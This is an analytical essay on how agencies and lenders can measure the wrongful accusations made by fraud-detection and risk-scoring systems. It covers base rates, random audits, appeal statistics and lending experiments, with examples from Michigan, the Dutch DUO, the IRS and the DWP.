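Before the pandemic, deliberate fraud accounted for about a quarter of overpayments in unemployment insurance. A quarter of 10.6% is just under 3%, close to the 2% to 3% that Gray quoted. An official who confused overpayments with fraud would have overestimated fraud about fourfold. Many people make a bigger mistake. In a 2021 poll, almost 60% of Americans thought it very or somewhat common for people to commit fraud to get food stamps.

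Actual fraud could be higher than the records suggest. Gilman acknowledges that there is no reliable data on recipients who sell their food stamps, and that states don't have to collect figures on overpayments in the main cash welfare programme. Kaaryn Gustafson, whom Gilman cites, found that some welfare recipients did not report all their income because nobody could live on the benefits alone. This is legally fraud, and most of it probably never enters the statistics. The evidence that fraud is low is therefore strong for unemployment insurance and weaker for cash welfare.

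Some officials have tested their suspicions. New York City began fingerprinting welfare applicants in 1995 to catch people claiming twice, and found 43 cases among 148,000 recipients. Los Angeles County spent $9.6 million on a similar scheme that caught two people in its first four months. Fingerprinting may have deterred others, so these counts are lower limits on how many people would have cheated. But for that number to reach even 1% of New York's recipients, the scheme would have had to deter more than thirty people for each one it caught.

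### When suspicion is right

Unemployment insurance fraud rose during the pandemic. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that it took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of all benefits paid in that time. An official who assumed such a rate in 2019 would have greatly overestimated fraud, and one who still assumed 3% in 2020 would have underestimated it. Michigan was among the states that missed the increase. An audit found that after March 2020 the state overpaid more than $6 billion on claims it should have flagged for review, according to Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023).

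Gilman attributes most of this fraud to criminal gangs that filed claims with stolen identities, rather than to people who had lost their jobs. A large share of claims can therefore be fraudulent even when few unemployed people are dishonest. An agency that responded by distrusting laid-off workers would have been roughly right about the amount of fraud but wrong about who was committing it.

Gilman cites a California audit which found that only 0.2% of the applicants flagged for an identity check turned out to be committing fraud. Claims from organised criminals, whose stolen data matched the records perfectly, passed the screening. If even a tenth of claims were fraudulent, picking the same number at random would have caught about fifty times as many cheats. The comparison is rough, because the national estimate is a share of money rather than of people, and an identity check may also miss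 a well-prepared thief. Officials were right to believe that fraud was widespread, but they could not have learned from an accurate base rate that nearly all their flags were wrong.

By December 2025, investigators had exposed what the press called "industrial-scale fraud" in Minnesota, where criminals had stolen from food, housing and other welfare programmes. In January 2026 the Trump administration cited the scandal when it froze childcare and welfare funding in several Democratic-led states, which Gilman describes as unconnected to the crimes. The administration had good evidence of fraud in Minnesota, but it needed separate evidence to justify suspecting the other states.

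## Which checks can reveal wrongful accusations

An agency can't work out the base rate, the detection rate or the wrongful-flag rate from the number of people flagged alone. It can measure each rate, but no single check covers all three, and some checks cost far more than others.

| Check | What it measures | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing down the expected flag rate before launch | Whether the flag rate fits the developers' assumptions | Almost nothing | A false assumption can make a fault look normal |
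| Investigating a random sample without seeing the flags | Base rate (q) and wrongful-flag rate (w) | Intrusion on honest people | Investigators can be wrong |
| Auditing random flagged cases | Share of flags that are wrongful | A few dozen investigations | Finds no missed cases |
| Auditing random passed cases | Missed cases, and so the detection rate (d) | Often 1,000 investigations or more | Too expensive to repeat often |
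| Counting successful appeals | A minimum number of wrongful flags | Falls mostly on the accused | Only some people appeal |
| Accepting some people the system would reject | What rejected people would have done | Losses when they default or offend | Other people may bear the harm |

### Predictions made before launch

Suppose tests suggest that a system catches 80% of cheats and flags 2% of honest people, and its developers think that between 2% and 10% of claimants cheat. They should expect it to flag between 3.6% and 9.8% of claimants. Before launch, they could commit to an inquiry if the rate goes above 12% or below 3%. If the system then flagged 32.5% of claimants, they would have to investigate, even if they had come to find that number plausible.

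This check would not alert the suspicious operator from the earlier example to his mistake. He thinks that 40% of claimants cheat, so he would write down a predicted flag rate of 33% and be satisfied with the actual rate of 32.5%. But his beliefs also imply that 96% of the flags are correct, when the true figure is 12%. If he had written that down too and then opened ten flagged files at random, he would have expected to find at most one honest person and would have found about nine. Checking several predictions helps because a false belief is much less likely to match all the results by coincidence than to match one.

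Britain's benefits department, DWP, has set expectations of this kind for Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks benefit claims. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20% of the claims the programme reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, less than DWP had expected. Yet the programme saved an estimated £581 million over three years, 11% more than expected. An agency with only a savings target would have had no reason to ask why it was finding fewer incorrect claims than expected.

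Gilman argues that the law should require agencies to test fraud-detection software before they use it. She also wants agencies and their suppliers to publish how many people they accuse, how many appeal, and how many cases turn out to be fraud, honest mistakes or wrongful accusations. Publishing these figures would help even if the agency learned nothing from them, because a reader who expects less fraud may be surprised by a number that the agency finds normal.

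### Random investigations by tax and benefit agencies

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long audited some taxpayers at random as well as those it suspects. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), a study carried out with the IRS, explains that the agency picks about 15,000 tax returns a year at random, within categories based on income and tax credits, and examines them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to train a model that selects suspicious returns for ordinary audits. It doesn't use the ordinary audits for the estimate or the training, so the model's selections can't bias either one.

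The sample need not be that large to estimate a single base rate. In 2018 the US Office of Management and Budget asked agencies to estimate their rates of improper payments to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. That takes about 200 random investigations if the true rate is 5%, and about 1,070 if it is near 50%. (Guidance from 2021 gave agencies more discretion.)

Random audits put honest taxpayers through a long examination, and critics object that they don't target areas where cheating is known to be common. Henderson and colleagues report that the IRS has been doing fewer of them and is under pressure to cut them further. They used data from past random audits to test whether the agency could combine its random and targeted audit programmes. When a model always chose the returns that looked most profitable to audit, its estimates for the whole population were badly biased.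 Choosing even a small share at random greatly reduced the bias, though some could remain.

They therefore propose giving riskier returns a higher chance of selection and recording each return's chance. In the estimate, a return with a one-in-ten chance then counts as ten returns, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance counts as a hundred. The estimate is right on average even if the model misjudges who is risky, but it varies more from sample to sample. This method would spare some honest people an audit while still checking the model.

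DWP has a smaller check of this kind on its model for Universal Credit advances, its only machine-learning model in live use at scale. Staff decide on a random sample of requests as well as the flagged ones, and DWP compares the two sets of decisions. It reports that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. If this means that staff found fraud three times as often among flagged requests, the result reveals little about how many flags were wrongful. If 5% of all requests were fraudulent, only 15% of the flags would be correct, but if 20% were, 60% would be.

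In a letter to Parliament, DWP estimated from its wider fraud statistics that fraud on advances cost between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25. Because this range starts at zero, it is hard to tell how much fraud the model should find. The comparison can also be biased if staff know which requests the model flagged.

From 2012, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to choose which students to check for falsely claiming the larger grant for those living away from home. By 2023, officials had visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of them, DutchNews.nl (2024) reports. After the press reported that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background, the education minister stopped the selection process, and DUO began checking a random sample. Random selection gives every student the same chance of a visit and could reveal the base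 rate of false claims, which the old method could not. DUO's progress report, *Stand van de uitvoering OCW 2026*, describes work on a permanent replacement.

Even without a random sample, a check can also show that an assumed base rate is wrong. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, set up by the Trump administration to cut federal spending, claimed that 40% of Social Security claims made by phone were fraudulent. When the Social Security Administration began screening these claims with AI, only two out of 110,000 had a high probability of fraud, Gilman reports. Those two were flagged, not proven fraudulent, and the screening may have missed others. But if 40% of the claims were fraudulent, the screening flagged only about one in 22,000 of them. The agency dropped the three-day delay that the screening had caused, but continued to screen claims.

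### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor can measure the wrongful-flag rate without assuming a base rate. She picks claimants at random, has investigators who haven't seen the flags establish which claimants are honest, and counts how many of the honest ones the system flagged.

Thirty honest people are enough for her to tell whether w is 2%, as in the sound system described earlier, or 30%, as in the faulty one. If she calls for an inquiry whenever the system has flagged four or more of them, she will raise a false alarm about a sound system 0.3% of the time and miss a faulty one 0.9% of the time. If 5% of claimants cheated, she would need to investigate about 32 people to find 30 honest ones, and even if 40% cheated, she would need only about 50.

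Smaller faults are much harder to find. Distinguishing a wrongful-flag rate of 2% from one of 4%, with a 5% risk of error in either direction, would require checking about 760 honest people. A fault can also appear after the audit, so an agency might do better to check 30 honest people every month than several hundred once.

If the agency lets her see only flagged cases, she can still estimate a minimum for w, the share of honest claimants who are flagged. Suppose the system flags 32.5% of all claimants, and nine out of ten randomly chosen flags are wrongful. Wrongful flags then make up about 29% of everyone screened. Since honest people can't outnumber everyone screened, w must be at least 29%, however many claimants are dishonest. Ten cases leave a wide margin of error, but even at its lower end, where 55% of flags are wrongful, w would be at least 18%.

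The detection rate, d, takes more work to measure because missed cheats are mixed in with many honest people. In the faulty system, about 1.5% of the people who pass are cheats. Investigating 1,000 people who passed would turn up about 15 cheats, enough to put d between 73% and 89%. An agency that cares mainly about wrongful flags can do this audit later.

All these figures depend on the investigators being right. If they treat honest mistakes as fraud, they will count some wrongly flagged people as dishonest, and w will look too low.

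### What appeals can and cannot show

An agency gets some evidence of wrongful accusations from appeals, without running an audit. According to DutchNews.nl (2023), DUO accused 10,000 students over ten years. About 6,000 appealed, and 20% of them won. Students also won 25% of almost 1,500 court cases.

If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least 1,200 of the 10,000 accusations, or 12%, were wrongful. If every failed appeal was also rightly rejected, only the other 4,000 students are in doubt, so at most 5,200 accusations, or 52%, were wrongful. In Michigan, so few people appealed that, by the same arithmetic, anywhere from 6% to 99% of all findings could have been wrongful.

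The reversal rate in Michigan was still a warning. Judges declined to uphold 92% of the findings they reviewed, and the agency later reversed 70% of those that nobody had appealed. The judges' figure therefore overstated the error rate across all findings, as would happen if people with strong cases were more likely to appeal, but it was much closer to the truth than the agency's confidence in its findings. The agency could have corrected for this bias by reviewing 100 randomly chosen unappealed findings. With a true rate of 70%, the estimate would have had a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

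A small number of appeals is weak evidence that a system works. People who don't appeal may be guilty, but they may also have missed a letter sent to an old address or think nobody will believe them. Losing an appeal is also weaker evidence of guilt than it seems. Gilman cites a Colorado study of food stamp fraud hearings in which judges accepted minimal evidence of intent, such as a signature on a complicated 16-page application form.

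Officials can also reverse decisions for reasons unrelated to whether the person was honest. The Dutch government has decided to undo every financial penalty that DUO imposed under the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained the information behind them unlawfully. Some of the penalized students probably had broken the rules, so the 100% reversal rate does not mean every accusation was false.

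Appeals may show who is being accused before they show how often the accusations are wrong. Journalists asked 32 lawyers about the 376 accused students they had represented, and 97% of the students had ethnic minority roots. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample, but the figure was high enough to justify further investigation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) then analyzed data on more than 250,000 students. DUO's system gave higher scores to students who were younger, lived near their parents or were in vocational education, and it rated students with a non-European migration background as high risk more often than other students.

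Privacy law often prevents auditors from getting data on ethnicity, so Holstege and colleagues also tried a program that repeatedly splits people into groups with different flag rates, then tests on separate data whether the largest difference could be due to chance. It picked out vocational students living near their parents, which matched the disparity the researchers already knew about. This check requires no investigations, but it measures only who gets flagged. To show that more of the flags in one group are wrongful, someone still has to find out which students told the truth.

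### Lending to people the system would reject

A lender has to experiment to check her rejections. The distrustful lender thought that only 40 of her 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, but 240 would have. Suppose she picks 30 of the 300 at random and lends to them. She expects about four to repay, but about 24 do. She loses money on about six loans and learns that most of her rejections were mistakes.

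Knowles and colleagues suggest a narrower experiment, in which the system decides at random whether to accept people whose scores are close to the threshold. This costs less, because the rejected applicants near the threshold are the ones most likely to repay. The lender can learn whether to move her threshold a little, but she learns nothing about people with much lower scores. To learn about them, she would have to give everyone at least a small chance of acceptance.

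Dennis Wei of IBM Research shows in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) that the best policy for someone who sees outcomes only for the applicants they accept is to start lenient and become stricter as results come in. His earlier paper, *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), sets out the reasoning for applicants who look identical on paper.

1. The lender begins with a belief about what share of the group will repay, expressed as if she had already seen some number of loans. Seven repayments out of ten means she expects 70%, but not very firmly.
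2. She works out her break-even rate, c. If a repaid loan earns £200 and a default loses £800, c is 80%.
3. She compares rejecting the next applicant, which is worth zero and teaches her nothing, with accepting him. Acceptance brings an immediate expected gain or loss, plus the value of being better informed about everyone who comes later.
4. If acceptance is worth more than zero in total, she lends, updates her belief when she sees the result, and returns to step 3.
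5. If it is not, she rejects him. She has then learned nothing, so she will reject the next applicant too, and she never lends to this group again.

In symbols, if p is the share she currently expects to repay and γ is how much she values the next decision relative to this one, the value V of her position is:

> V = max { p − c + γ × [p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default)], 0 }

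Early on, the result of one loan can change the lender's mind, so the information is valuable enough that she will lend even when p is below c. After hundreds of loans, another result changes little, so the lowest p at which she will lend rises towards c.

A simplified example shows why it can pay to lend at an expected loss. Suppose the lender thinks it equally likely that 90% or 50% of the group would repay. She therefore expects 70% to repay, so the next loan should lose her £100. If she considered only that loan, she would refuse everybody forever. If she instead makes ten loans and continues only if at least eight are repaid, she should lose about £960 during the trial but gain about £2,500 overall, counting each loan as worth 1% less than the one before.

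Even if 90% of the group would repay, there is a 7% chance that fewer than eight of the first ten do. The trial would then lead the lender to drop a good group, and she would never discover her mistake. Wei's policy decides again after each loan, but bad luck can also make it stop too early. Wei shows that a lender who values the distant future as much as the present should instead always keep some chance of acceptance, whatever she has seen so far.

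The policy also gives little protection against firm distrust. If the lender enters her starting belief as 500 repayments out of 1,000, the calculation treats it like real experience, and she rejects the first applicant. She can learn about applicants under the policy only if her starting belief includes some uncertainty. The calculation also counts the loss from a rejection as zero, because nobody observes what the rejected person lost, so the lender takes chances on applicants to learn about them only as far as her future profit justifies.

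When applicants' recorded characteristics differ, the 2021 paper runs a separate version of the policy for each type of applicant. When there are too many types, it uses a classifier to estimate the chance of repayment and how uncertain that estimate is. In experiments with artificial and real data, the policy consistently earned more than the alternatives when the number of types was limited.

When several people make the decisions, a researcher may not need an experiment. Suppose a bank assigns applicants to its loan officers at random. A strict officer accepts 60 out of 100 and 57 repay, so the repayment rate for all applicants could be from 57% to 97%. A lenient colleague accepts 90 out of 100 and 81 repay, which narrows the range to between 81% and 91%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea and proves that the most lenient decision-maker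 gives the best lower limit. The method doesn't work if officers choose their own cases, or if the bank runs everyone through one program with one threshold.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

Knowles and colleagues also suggest using the band around the threshold to decide which cases a human should handle. Their diagrams show that software with a wide band makes far fewer wrongful flags than software with a distrustful threshold, and misses no more cheats. However, the diagrams include only the software's decisions.

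The most distrustful system in the worked example flagged 5,321 of 9,500 honest people. If it flagged only people who scored below −0.47 and referred everyone between −0.47 and 2.15 to staff, its own wrongful flags would fall to 64. Staff would then decide 5,590 cases, 5,257 of them involving honest people. If they wrongly treated one in five of those honest people as cheats, they would add about 1,050 wrongful flags. The total would still be much lower than before, but this approach would require enough staff to read more than half the files.

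Referral also fails to correct a false base rate, because the software refers only the cases it scores as uncertain. In the same example, a person who scores −0.47 is equally likely to be honest or dishonest when 5% of people are dishonest. A system using a base rate of 50% would put the chance that she is dishonest at 95%, and might never refer her. Knowles and colleagues recognise that referral works only if the software's stated confidence is accurate. That accuracy requires a sound estimate of the base rate.

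Reviewers who can see a flag correct some mistakes. DUO's officials visited 27,000 students and did not accuse about 17,000 of them. But according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, DUO noticed "a certain bias" in the reports of its external inspectors, so the inspectors may have added errors too. Michigan's agency later withdrew 44% of the fraud findings that an investigator had handled after the software did.

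Gilman describes two habits that could explain such failures. Automation bias is believing a computer because it seems objective, and selective adherence is following it when it agrees with what one already thinks. A distrustful reviewer might therefore readily accept the computer's decision to flag someone but question its decision to clear them. The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to face significant decisions made solely by a machine, but a reviewer who approves every flag may do little to protect the person accused. An agency could test its reviewers by giving two of them the same file and showing the flag to only one.

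### Humble trust

Knowles and colleagues draw these measures from a practice that D'Cruz calls humble trust, which does not require trusting everybody. People who practice it question whether their own feelings of trust and distrust are justified, are curious about who might respond well to being trusted, and commit to avoiding distrust of trustworthy people.

In their version for software, developers should be skeptical of the information a system uses, assume that they are missing something relevant, and look for other ways people can show they are reliable. Lenders in East Africa, for example, have used mobile phone records to assess people without bank accounts. Knowles and colleagues also cite a method by Bakker and others that keeps collecting information about a person until the system is certain enough. Better information separates honest people from dishonest ones more clearly, which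 reduces both kinds of error. But it also means collecting more data about people who often have little choice, and Gilman's main complaint about welfare agencies is that they already watch poor people too closely.

Curiosity leads to random acceptance and to Wei's policy. Commitment means giving more weight to the harm of wrongful flags, even if that makes the system somewhat less efficient. Knowles and colleagues recommend referring uncertain cases to people. They also recommend that an ethics board consider these harms before anyone builds the system, that rejected people get an explanation they can act on, and that developers monitor who receives negative decisions and why.

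Of the design measures, monitoring comes closest to addressing the paper's claim that distrust can blind developers to a system's mistakes. But if distrustful developers regard a high flag rate as proof of success, they can read a monitoring report the same way. To be skeptical of their own distrust, they would also have to question the base rate of dishonesty they assume, and none of the measures asks them to test it directly. Recording a prediction before launch and checking a random sample blind would provide that test.

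### Who pays for finding out

The most obvious objection to experiments is that some of the people an organisation accepts will turn out to be dishonest or dangerous. A bank can choose to risk its own money on 30 loans, though a borrower who defaults also damages her credit record. A court that releases random defendants exposes strangers to possible crimes without their consent. For bail, comparing strict and lenient judges is therefore easier to defend than releasing people at random.

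Refusing to experiment also harms people, though they are harder to see. If 240 out of 300 rejections are wrong, the current policy harms 240 people to avoid 60 defaults, and it will do the same among the next 1,000 applicants. Gilman quotes the public policy scholars Herd and Moynihan, who point out that credit card companies and grocery stores accept some fraud rather than make their services impossible to use. Benefit agencies can reduce the risk further, because a random audit lets an investigator check a doubtful claim before the agency pays it.

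An organisation that benefits from flagging people has little reason to look for wrongful flags. Knowles and colleagues concede that the harm of misplaced distrust is hard to connect to an organisation's profits. Gilman quotes a former caseworker who said that staff could lose their jobs for paying people too much but faced no consequences for turning away people who qualified. DUO knew as early as 2010 that its employees were mainly choosing vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits. According to Erasmus Magazine, this did not prompt anyone to examine the risk profile further, and the agency went years without evaluating it.

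Gilman proposes that software companies pay a penalty when their accusations turn out to be unfounded. That would give them a reason to prevent wrongful flags, but also a reason to dispute every reversal. It would also leave the agency's incentives unchanged, so someone outside the agency, which could be a national audit office, would have to choose the random sample and hide from investigators which cases were flagged.
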